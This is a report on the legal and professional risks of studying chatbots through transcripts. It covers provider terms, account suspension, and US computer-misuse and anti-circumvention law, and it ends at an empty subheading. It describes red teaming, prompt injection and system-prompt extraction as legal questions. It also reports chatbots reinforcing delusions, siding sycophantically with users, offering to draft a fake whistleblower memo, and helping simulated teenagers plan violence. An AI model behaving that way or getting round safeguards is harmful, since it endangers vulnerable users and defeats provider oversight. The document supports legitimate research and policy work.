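# Legal and professional risk in studying language models through transcripts, and the norms of the work

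## What research through transcripts is and who does it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on language models. The companies that offer these models, called providers, keep most of the models' internal workings private, so people outside the companies usually study a model by writing to it, saving the exchange and looking for patterns in the replies. The saved record, which includes both the researcher's inputs and the model's replies, is called a transcript. This kind of research is behavioural, meaning that it studies what a model does in response to inputs and doesn't require access to its internal workings.

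Outsiders have little choice but to study language models through transcripts. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, gives the usual reason, which is that nobody can inspect a chatbot's safeguards directly without the source code, the training data or the provider's underlying instructions. Outsiders therefore have to ask the chatbot questions and infer the safeguards from its answers.

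### Three ways to reach a model

Most people use a language model through a chat website or phone app. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive the reply. A third option is to download the model itself, which is possible because some developers publish their models' weights, the huge set of numbers that largely make up a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, places these options on a scale from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, to models whose weights, code and training data are all public.

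With a chat product or an API, the model runs on the provider's machines. The provider can log the exchange, filter it, change the model at any time or close the account. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service and usage policies (together, its "terms"). Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five large providers and found that they leave researchers unsure what counts as legitimate use.

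A researcher who downloads a model's weights runs the model on their own computer, so there is no account to close, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The download usually comes with a licence, which grants permission to use and copy the model, sometimes with conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing them. It found that 61.4% had a permissive licence of the kind open-source programmers use, which leaves almost no room for limits on what people do with the model. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Even where such a policy might bind someone, the developer often has no practical way to monitor use after the download.

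(An open model does not always mean a downloaded one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes tests of nine chatbots, one of them a Llama model whose weights are public, all reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Someone who works this way has downloaded nothing and is again a customer on somebody else's machines.)

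Researchers cannot always avoid these issues by downloading a model, because many of the most widely used models are not available for download. Results can also differ depending on whether a model is reached through a chat product or an API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to the chat products and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, covering seven systems and nine standard tests. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, a modest difference, but some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user regardless of the merits. The systems' rankings also carried over only loosely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match.

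An earlier and smaller comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It tested two older ChatGPT models on simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. With ChatGPT-4o, replies in the chat product referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as replies through the API, although OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as stand-ins for the chat versions. Neither team could confirm that the chat product and the API used exactly the same model, so part of the difference may come from the model and part from the product around it. For a researcher who wants to know what the public gets, the cause hardly matters, because API results are evidence only about the API.

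Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, describe outsiders as choosing between questioning the real chatbot by hand and questioning a copy of it by program. Using a program is faster, probably cheaper and covers many more prompts, but the copy may not behave like the original. Wang and colleagues avoided this choice by writing software that operates the chat products' own web pages. This is the most realistic way to test at scale, but they warn that a platform's terms may restrict such automation, even for research.

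### What a transcript holds and what it leaves out

A transcript may omit several things that shaped the replies, even though it looks complete and the reader can follow every step of the exchange.

One missing piece is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before the user's first message. Users of a chat product never see it. Copies circulate publicly, though they may not be accurate, and Wang and colleagues added them to their API requests to test whether the API would then behave like the chat product. The replies varied more from run to run, much as they did in the chat product, but the accuracy gap between the two only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. So a researcher cannot reliably make up for a missing system prompt by using a leaked one.

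The exact model version is also missing. A chat product displays a name, such as "GPT 5.4 Thinking", but providers generally do not reveal which build produced a given reply, and they change builds without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with another tester's results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed protective ones by roughly ten to one. In October, protective behaviours outweighed harmful ones by about the same ratio. Someone who tried in October to reproduce accurate transcripts from August would therefore have had grounds to call them false.

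Answers also vary by chance. At each step, a model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software draws one. Sampling settings, the best known being temperature, control how often the draw departs from the most likely fragment. Providers choose these settings for their chat products and do not show them. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. When Wang and colleagues put each question five times, any two runs were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat products and 96.9% through the APIs.

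The last gap is the most troublesome because a model's answers vary by chance and the researcher holds the missing information. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 50 tries. A person who asks 200 times will collect about four such answers, and any one of them, published alone, looks like the result of a single try. Software makes it easy to discard the other tries. For example, the tool in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* includes a rollback function, which returns a conversation to an earlier point so that it can continue differently. There are good reasons to use this function, but a transcript of the final branch does not by itself show that other branches existed.

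How much a careful researcher can record depends heavily on the route:

| | Chat product | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Provider's machines | Provider's machines | Researcher's own machines |
| What governs its use | Terms | Terms | Licence, sometimes with a use policy |
| System prompt | Provider's, hidden | Researcher's own, if any | Researcher's own, if any |
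| Sampling settings | Provider's, not shown | Researcher can set some | Researcher sets them |
| Exact version | Not shown | Named, but outsiders cannot verify it | A fixed file the researcher keeps |
| Discarded attempts | Known only if the researcher reports them | Same | Same |

Norms for reporting these details exist, though nothing about a transcript forces anyone to follow them.

### From one conversation to tens of thousands

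At the smallest scale, a researcher reads one long conversation closely. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a second model playing the user. For the half that took place in the chat product, research assistants copied the text back and forth by hand. The team graded every reply, but some of their most telling evidence comes from single exchanges that they quote and discuss. In one, the simulated user raised a conspiracy theory about vaccines. The conversation moved on to cold storage and barcode tracking, and ChatGPT-4o later offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then to write a fake official denial to go with it. Close reading shows how the conversation reached that point, which a score for the whole conversation would not, but reading one conversation can't show how common the pattern is.

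The largest transcript studies can be mostly automated. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 32,555 conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 starting scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 variants. A model then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots, all through APIs, and another model marked the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria under ordinary conditions and 24.9% when a system prompt stated the user's age and called for extra care. A sample this large allows comparisons that a single conversation can't support, but no teenager took part, and no person marked most of the conversations.

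Much of this work, large and small, is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output to find its flaws. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. Some treated the job as open exploration and others as classification, depending largely on their discipline. Either way, the prompts are meant to provoke failures or harmful output, so a log of them may look much like misuse to the provider.

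### Who does the work

An independent researcher is someone the provider does not employ or pay and has not selected. Independent researchers may still be affiliated with an institution. Kirgis's co-authors include people at Princeton, one at a secondary school and one who gives no institution, and they count as independent here because they approached ChatGPT as customers.

Journalists and campaign groups approach it the same way, with publicity as an open aim. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots from accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. According to Gizmodo, two prompts in each script suggested that the user had violence in mind and two more asked for help with it. The testers ran each combination twice from accounts in the United States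 and the European Union, which produced 720 replies. Eight of the ten chatbots gave assistance in more than half of their replies, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported. The group had used the same approach on ChatGPT the year before, and the Associated Press itself reviewed more than three hours of those exchanges, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), a check that few transcripts get before they make the news.

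An external evaluator does similar testing under an agreement with the provider, often before release and sometimes with deeper access than any customer has. An employee does it as part of the job. Both have permission, and in return they accept limits on what they may test or say. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wrote that only a relatively small group of researchers selected by the companies had legal authorization to probe the risks of models already in public use. Researchers outside that group were subject to the providers' ordinary terms of service.

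### What can go wrong for the researcher

Loss of access is the most immediate risk. A provider can suspend or throttle a researcher's account, which may also disrupt other work that depends on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute post argues that this prospect alone may deter people from doing the research, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Civil claims are lawsuits for money or a court order. A provider might sue for breach of its terms, and a third party might sue over something in a published transcript, such as personal information or copyrighted text. Criminal cases are brought by the state, and the most important statutes here prohibit unauthorized access to computers. The main American statute of this kind, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

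A researcher's career can suffer even if nobody has legal grounds to act against them. Their contract may not be renewed, or they may not be invited to test the next model, and they may never learn why.

For each of these, what a rule permits a company to do can differ from what companies have done, which is hard to establish. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers enforced their terms to varying degrees, often with little openness about how. There is also a chilling effect, which leaves no record of a dispute, when researchers avoid studies or withhold findings for fear of the consequences.

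### An invented case

A single set of facts makes the rules easier to compare. The following case is invented.

A doctoral student wants to know how a chatbot responds to teenagers. The student pays for an account, accepting the provider's terms, and has no other agreement with the provider. The student uses the account to run 2,000 scripted conversations while posing as a 15-year-old, then publishes all the transcripts.

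Real studies have done most of this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as children younger than 15, and Mock and colleagues ran many times more than 2,000 conversations. The last step is unusual. Mock and colleagues published their scoring criteria, prompts, methods and some example conversations, but withheld the full transcripts because some contained requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

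## What providers' terms forbid and how accounts are suspended

The student in the invented case accepted a contract by opening an account, and such a contract usually consists of several documents. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and require customers to follow OpenAI's usage policies and a separate policy on sharing and publication. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, override the main agreement where the two conflict. Individual customers of Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which incorporate its *Usage Policy* (2026).

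The contract that applies depends on how a team accesses the model. Both companies have separate agreements for API customers, so a team that tests both the chat product and the API, as Kirgis and colleagues did with ChatGPT, has two contracts with the same company. Some rules apply however the team gets access. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller that bills them.

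### Clauses that touch research

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict much the same activities, but their wording differs in ways that matter to researchers. Both companies' consumer terms were still in force in July 2026.

| Activity | OpenAI: Terms of Use, effective 1 January 2026 | Anthropic: Consumer Terms, effective 8 October 2025, and Usage Policy, effective 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorization |
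| Automated collection | No extracting data or output by program | No scraping; no bots or scripts except through an API key or with explicit permission |
| Reverse engineering | No attempt to discover source code or "underlying components", including models | No reverse engineering or reducing the service to "human-readable form" |
| Training on outputs | Forbidden for models that compete with OpenAI | Forbidden for any AI model without prior authorization |
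| False personas | Registration details must be accurate; no passing off output as human-written | Account details must be correct; no fake personas that mislead people |
| Accounts | No sharing | No sharing; no extra accounts to avoid detection or get round a ban |
| Research exception | None | None in general; a few sections have narrow ones |

The rule on safeguards affects red teaming more than other work. Anthropic's examples of bypassing a guardrail include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". A researcher who asks a plain dangerous question, hoping for a refusal, could fairly argue that asking is not bypassing. But other parts of the Usage Policy forbid certain requests in themselves, including "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm and requesting methods of purging. Their wording covers these requests even when the researcher only wants to find out whether Claude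 will refuse.

Anthropic makes an explicit exception in its section on computer security, which permits research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. This helps someone who uses Claude to test their own server, but does little for someone who tests Claude itself, because Anthropic owns Claude.

The rules on automation cover the kind of access that Wang and colleagues' software relied on. A researcher who wants to stay within the terms can use the API, but this doesn't test what the public gets. The researcher can also copy conversations by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues' assistants did, but this yields fewer of them. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on extracting output by program.

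OpenAI's clause on reverse engineering is broad enough that it could cover some conversations. Asking ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt is arguably an attempt to discover an underlying component, though measuring how often it gives bad medical advice is not, on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's *Business terms* also ban "model extraction", which means reconstructing a model from its answers.

Persona rules mostly protect people, and a chatbot is not a person as these contracts use the word. Anthropic forbids fake personas that mislead an audience about where content came from or convince people that they are talking to a human. Its Consumer Terms also forbid using the service "to deceive any person". A tester who gives Claude an invented age in conversation probably breaks neither rule. However, both companies require accurate registration details, so opening an account for an imaginary 13-year-old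 would breach their terms whatever the account's purpose.

Anthropic also forbids conduct, whatever the research method, that it reasonably believes exposes it to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms". An unflattering transcript may well harm a company's reputation. A researcher could reply that the clause governs use of the service, and that publication happens later and elsewhere. Anthropic could still cite the clause to justify suspending a critic, but that is not evidence that it has done so.

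### Five providers compared

The terms of Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are shorter or more scattered. Davidson and colleagues collected these terms, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in November 2025 and reported no changes by January 2026. They copied each clause of Anthropic's terms, the most comprehensive, into a table, then added any clauses from the other four companies that Anthropic's lacked. They sorted the clauses into categories and considered what each would mean for ordinary users and for researchers.

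Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories in the team's overview, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. These counts are a poor measure of strictness, because the team drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which made those two likely to come out highest, and because a short rule can forbid as much as a long one. All five companies prohibit abuse of the platform, a category that often includes breaching guardrails and getting around bans. A vague version of that rule may be worse for a researcher than Anthropic's detailed one, because it leaves the provider more to decide afterwards.

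Davidson and colleagues found that Google has terms for the Gemini API, wider terms for its APIs and a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and users have to work out which of them apply. Google bars users from impersonating someone or creating a fake persona to mislead others, and DeepSeek also has a rule against impersonation. xAI names Texas as the place for settling disputes and DeepSeek names Hangzhou, so contesting a suspension would be expensive for most researchers.

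The paper mainly discusses what it calls grey areas, where researchers cannot tell whether legitimate work is allowed. In security research, OpenAI had to review and approve any use for "national security or intelligence purposes", but the team found no direct link for requesting approval. A project might break this rule merely because a defence ministry funds it. OpenAI also barred using profiling or personal traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The team thought this would rule out using OpenAI's models to look for online signs of terrorism.

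Anthropic barred systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI barred classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Much computational social science does one or the other. The rules on impersonation and manipulative techniques create difficulties for psychologists, because they make no clear allowance for experiments that compare a chatbot with a human partner or that temporarily mislead volunteers with an ethics committee's approval.

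Most of these problems affect researchers who use a model to study people. The terms are less ambiguous for those who study the model itself. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit work on how easily guardrails break, "red-teaming or not", despite its importance.

Anthropic's later Usage Policy, in force since 12 November 2026, keeps some of these restrictions, including the one on inferring emotions. The same section exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, authorised security research and journalism, but only if the work does not serve a purpose that the section prohibits. Inferring emotions is on the prohibited list, so a social scientist who studies emotions in anonymised transcripts could be unable to tell whether the exemption applies.

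As a remedy, Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight. University researchers usually have an ethics committee to provide that oversight, but many independent researchers don't, so the addendum might leave out some of the people who now have the least protection. The team worked only from documents and says interviews with affected researchers would be a useful check on its conclusions.

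### Why bulk collection can look like distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. US agencies issued an advisory about it in September 2026, which presumably gives providers more reason to look closely at bulk traffic.

Someone trying to distil Claude and a researcher studying how Claude treats teenagers both write thousands of varied prompts, send them by program and save every reply. They differ in what they later do with the replies, on computers that Anthropic cannot see.

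The volumes in real studies are large enough to cause confusion. Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers held an average of about 1,800 conversations with each chatbot, which could mean some 36,000 replies from a single one. Many of the prompts must have been similar, since the team used several variants of each scenario. Researchers change one detail at a time to see which detail matters, but in a log this repetition looks like automated use.

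Dividing a large run among the accounts of a laboratory's members would make things worse. Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or to send similar inputs that otherwise break its policy, and OpenAI forbids bypassing its rate limits, the caps on how much a customer may send in a given time. The laboratory may only want to meet a deadline, but both companies have written rules against this pattern.

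Providers differ in what training they forbid. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its services agreement for API customers does too, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits using output to train any AI model without prior authorization. A researcher who trains a small classifier to sort replies into safe and unsafe, using several thousand of Claude's answers, therefore needs Anthropic's permission even though the classifier competes with nobody. Marking replies with an existing model, as Mock and colleagues did, involves no training, so it doesn't raise this question.

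Once thousands of transcripts are online, a stranger who may never have accepted Anthropic's terms can train a model on them. The researcher who published them has not trained a model, but a provider could still regard a very large public collection as a way around its rule on training. The wording of the rule doesn't make clear whether it is.

### From a flag to a closed account

Enforcement begins with monitoring. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection systems, and the company's products include filters that can block an answer while the model is producing it. According to the Usage Policy, being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, which should reassure red teamers, whose work produces hundreds of refusals.

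A flag can affect a researcher's work even if the account is not suspended. Under its Consumer Terms, Anthropic may train models on conversations flagged for safety review, even when the customer has opted out of training. Anthropic could therefore train a later Claude on a researcher's test questions. If that model did better on the same test, the researcher would have trouble telling whether it had become safer in general or had only learned from those questions.

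The provider may then send a warning. In 2024 OpenAI warned users who had asked one of its models about its hidden reasoning, the text the model produces on the way to an answer, which users do not see in full. Some people ask such questions out of curiosity and others for research, and it is hard to tell which from the prompt. Ordinary behavioural research also comes close to what OpenAI's clause on underlying components forbids, because researchers often want to learn how a model reached its answer.

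A provider can suspend an account without warning the user first. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access if it suspects they *may* have violated the policy, and it does not promise to take these measures in order. Its Consumer Terms also allow it to suspend access at any time without notice. OpenAI lists three grounds for suspension: a breach of its terms or policies, a legal obligation, or use that could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The last is so broad that the list may not protect a researcher much.

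Anthropic reported a more severe measure in September 2026, when it described blocking researchers because their work might contribute to bioweapons. Anthropic's section on weapons contains no general exception for research, though people can apply for adjusted safeguards through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program. Someone studying Claude's own behaviour would not obviously qualify for either.

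A suspended customer can appeal. OpenAI directs appeals to its support team, and Anthropic's Consumer Terms refer customers to an online support centre for the procedure. Neither company commits in its terms to giving reasons, showing the evidence or deciding by a certain date. OpenAI also reserves the right to delete accounts, so a researcher who keeps transcripts only in the account could lose them while waiting for a decision.

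If an appeal fails, legal action is rarely worth the money. OpenAI's standard terms, which apply outside Europe, send most disputes to private arbitration after 60 days of trying to settle informally, unless the customer opted out in time. OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap is the same, except that it counts only six months of payments. Where the law upholds these caps, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much work they lost because of the suspension.

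Many breaches probably lead to nothing. Davidson and colleagues point to xAI, which said it would suspend people who used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. By early January 2026, they wrote, little had been done and the images kept coming. If a provider can be that slow with conduct so harmful, a researcher's technical breach could easily pass unnoticed. But OpenAI's terms also provide that failing to enforce a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later, so a researcher who has broken a rule for years without trouble has no promise of being left alone. (Formal promises not to suspend researchers do exist in some places, and they are a different matter from tolerance.)

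### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced that from 12 November users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Research can look very much like this, because a test of how Claude responds to threats or insults has to repeat them many times.

Anthropic says its rule against cruelty to Claude is meant only for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports. Anthropic also listed several things the rule does not cover, including "model testing and research", according to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026).

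This exception for research is narrow. Anthropic put it in the announcement, but the policy itself contains only the word "needless", so a researcher relying on the policy would have to argue that an experiment serves a need. The exception also applies only to the cruelty rule. SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that red teaming Claude is fine, because the separate rule against bypassing safeguards still requires prior authorization.

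The usual sanction is mild, in that Claude ends the abusive conversation. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this ability "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". Anthropic first gave it to some Claude models in August 2025, as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* notes that the user can start a new chat. Anthropic can also suspend accounts under its general power to do so, which covers this rule like every other in the policy. Suspension may matter more to API customers, since Anthropic describes the ability to end conversations as a feature of Claude.ai and Claude Code.

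Even the mild sanction of ending a conversation causes problems for a study of abusive conversations. Claude ends the conversations that have gone worst, so the transcripts that stop early are not a random sample. An average over all the replies would include too few from the late stages of the harshest exchanges, which are probably the ones the study was about.

None of this applies to a downloaded model. In September 2026 the AI Torture Chamber project drew public anger by altering the internal signals of open-weight models so that they produced expressions of suffering. It used no Claude model, so Anthropic's rules did not apply. Critics urged people to report the project in large numbers to GitHub, which hosted its code. SmarterArticles found conflicting accounts of what followed. Some outlets reported that the page had disappeared, but GitHub told The Independent that it had not removed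 the content, and the newspaper reported that GitHub had added a warning. A researcher who doesn't use a model provider may still depend on a company that hosts the results.

### The invented case under these terms

Assume that the student registered truthfully and claimed to be 15 only in conversation.

Under OpenAI's terms, a 15-year-old may use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, so posing as one does not by itself suggest a breach. Anthropic requires customers to be at least 18, so a reviewer who saw a Claude user claiming to be 15 would have reason to think the account holder was too young, and the student would have to explain the pose.

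Whether the student broke the providers' terms depends largely on how they ran the conversations. A script operating the chat product would break Anthropic's rule against automated access and very probably OpenAI's rule against extracting output. Copying by hand would break neither rule, but at five minutes each, the 2,000 conversations would take about 167 hours. The API would be quicker, but it has a different contract and isn't the product the student set out to study.

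A realistic simulated teenager in distress might also ask about ways of self-harming, which Anthropic's policy treats as soliciting methods. A scenario involving abuse could lead to a report to the authorities, because Anthropic commits to reporting when it detects that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. The authorities might then spend time looking for a child who does not exist. This is plausible, since Mock and colleagues' scenarios included disclosures of abuse.

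Publication raises the question of who owns the model's replies. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic does too, but "subject to your compliance with our Terms", so an earlier breach, such as the script, could weaken the student's claim to the replies in every transcript.

Either company could therefore suspend the student's account on several grounds, without having to show that the research had hurt anyone. Whether breaking the terms could also be a crime depends on computer-misuse law. If Anthropic banned the student with a few hundred conversations still to run, opening a second account to finish them would break the terms again. A friend who lent the student an account would also break the terms.

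## Computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law

A researcher who breaks a provider's terms usually risks losing their account and perhaps being sued for breach of contract. Laws against breaking into computers carry heavier penalties, including prison, and companies have sometimes argued that a customer who ignores their terms has in effect broken in. American courts have become less receptive to that argument since 2020. But it is still unclear how these laws apply to a language model, where the only barrier may be the model's refusal to answer.

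### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984. Its central provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The first phrase covers people who have no permission to use the computer at all, and the second covers people who may use it but obtain information in it that they are not entitled to. Courts apply the Act to practically any computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind a chatbot.

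A basic violation of this provision carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person did it for financial gain. A company that sues must generally have lost at least $5,000. As Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar point out in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), the Supreme Court has indicated that these losses must come from technological harm. A provider that suffered only bad publicity from a transcript would therefore have trouble suing under the Act.

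For years, judges disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorized access just by breaking a website's rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the academics asked a federal court in Washington to rule that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. In March 2020 the judge held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. Because the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the constitutional claim as moot. The academics' plan closely resembles the invented case, though other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

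The Supreme Court took up the wider question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, against his department's rules. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Under what it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot get into a computer, and the same applies to particular files, folders or databases within it. Van Buren could get into the database, so his improper purpose did not matter.

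In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer system off limits, or whether a contract can too. A provider could therefore still argue that a clause in its terms does so. It would have to explain how that clause differed from the rule Van Buren broke, which would be difficult if the clause only restricted how customers used something they could already access.

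Under these two rulings, the student in the invented case is fairly safe from the CFAA while the account remains open. The provider has given the student access to the chatbot, and posing as a 15-year-old and running a script both concern how the student uses that access.

Opening a second account after a ban is much riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected data from Facebook with users' permission and carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The federal appeals court for the western states held the company liable for continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission, though breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough on its own. An automated ban notice may be less explicit than a lawyer's letter, but a student who read the notice and returned under another account could hardly claim to have believed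 they still had permission.

### Whether a prompt can be unauthorised access

The law is less clear when a customer with a valid account gets a model to do something its developer meant to prevent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Albert and colleagues discuss direct injection, in which the user types the instructions, and indirect injection, in which someone places them in material the model will read later, such as a web page. They found little if any earlier work on how the CFAA applies to common attacks of this kind. They concluded that "a reasonable case can be made" that both forms violate the Act, even when the purpose is good-faith security testing.

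The argument for liability depends on treating parts of a chatbot as separate areas with their own gates. When a customer sends a prompt, a safety filter checks it, and the provider's software then combines it with the hidden system prompt before the model processes it. If the system prompt is a separate area, a customer who words a question so that the model recites it has obtained information from behind a closed gate. Having an account would be no defence, because the test in *Van Buren* also applies to separate areas within a computer that the customer is otherwise allowed to use.

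The argument against liability is that the customer typed text into an input box the provider supplied, and the provider's own software replied. If a model refuses a question 49 times and answers it on the fiftieth, it is hard to say that a gate was down for the first 49 attempts and up for the last. The case for liability is weaker still when the answer is harmful but not secret. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice, it generates that advice in response to the question, so the teenager has not opened a restricted file. Albert and colleagues accept that courts could read the Act more narrowly than they themselves do, partly because its drafters had different computer systems in mind.

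They also consider a defence under the First Amendment. Most prompts are in ordinary English, so punishing someone for writing one looks more like punishing speech than punishing password guessing does. Whether the defence works might depend on the form of the prompt, since some prompts are computer code or odd strings of words.

The legal scholar Ido Kilovaty argues in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime. He allows that some manipulation may be acceptable as protected speech or security research. He is particularly worried about prompts that produce ready-to-run malicious code, which are very different from the prompts a researcher would use to count how often a chatbot refers a distressed teenager to a helpline.

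A separate part of the CFAA applies to anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer, whether or not they were authorized to access it. A large research run might slow a service down, but this part would apply only if the researcher intended the damage, and most researchers need the service to keep working.

The CFAA poses little risk to a study of a chatbot's ordinary answers, such as the student's scripted conversations, and a more serious one to a study that extracts hidden instructions or other people's data. Companies use the word "hacking" more loosely. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI complained that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit and was not suing anyone under the CFAA.

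### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. The findings must also be used mainly to promote the security or safety of the kind of device or service accessed, or of its users.

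Much behavioural research does not obviously fit this definition. For example, if a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women, nobody can use that flaw to break into anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, says that AI researchers test for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery, which may not count as "security" or "safety" issues. The policy uses the word "safety" to describe the purpose of the findings, but the flaw itself must concern security. Research on a chatbot that coaches teenagers in self-harm may therefore not qualify, even if the chatbot is plainly unsafe.

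Another part of the policy would help the student more. It bars prosecutors from charging someone merely for breaking a website's terms, and one of the department's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. This covers bias audits whether or not anyone calls them security research. It does not help someone who returns to a site after the owner has clearly withdrawn permission.

The policy also has limits that apply to every researcher. Albert and colleagues stress that the department could change it at any time. It does not bind state prosecutors, and California's computer-crime statute is very similar to the CFAA. It also does not stop a company from suing. In 2024 the department was considering whether to protect people who disclose flaws in AI systems, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

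### Section 1201 and the exemption that researchers asked for

A separate American law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A person can break this law without copying anything illegally, because bypassing the measure is itself a violation.

The section's scope depends on two definitions. To circumvent a measure means to decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password clearly fits the second definition, but a chatbot's refusal to discuss poisons is much harder to describe that way.

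Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the section is preventing, or is likely to prevent, lawful uses of a particular class of works.

#### Who asked and who objected

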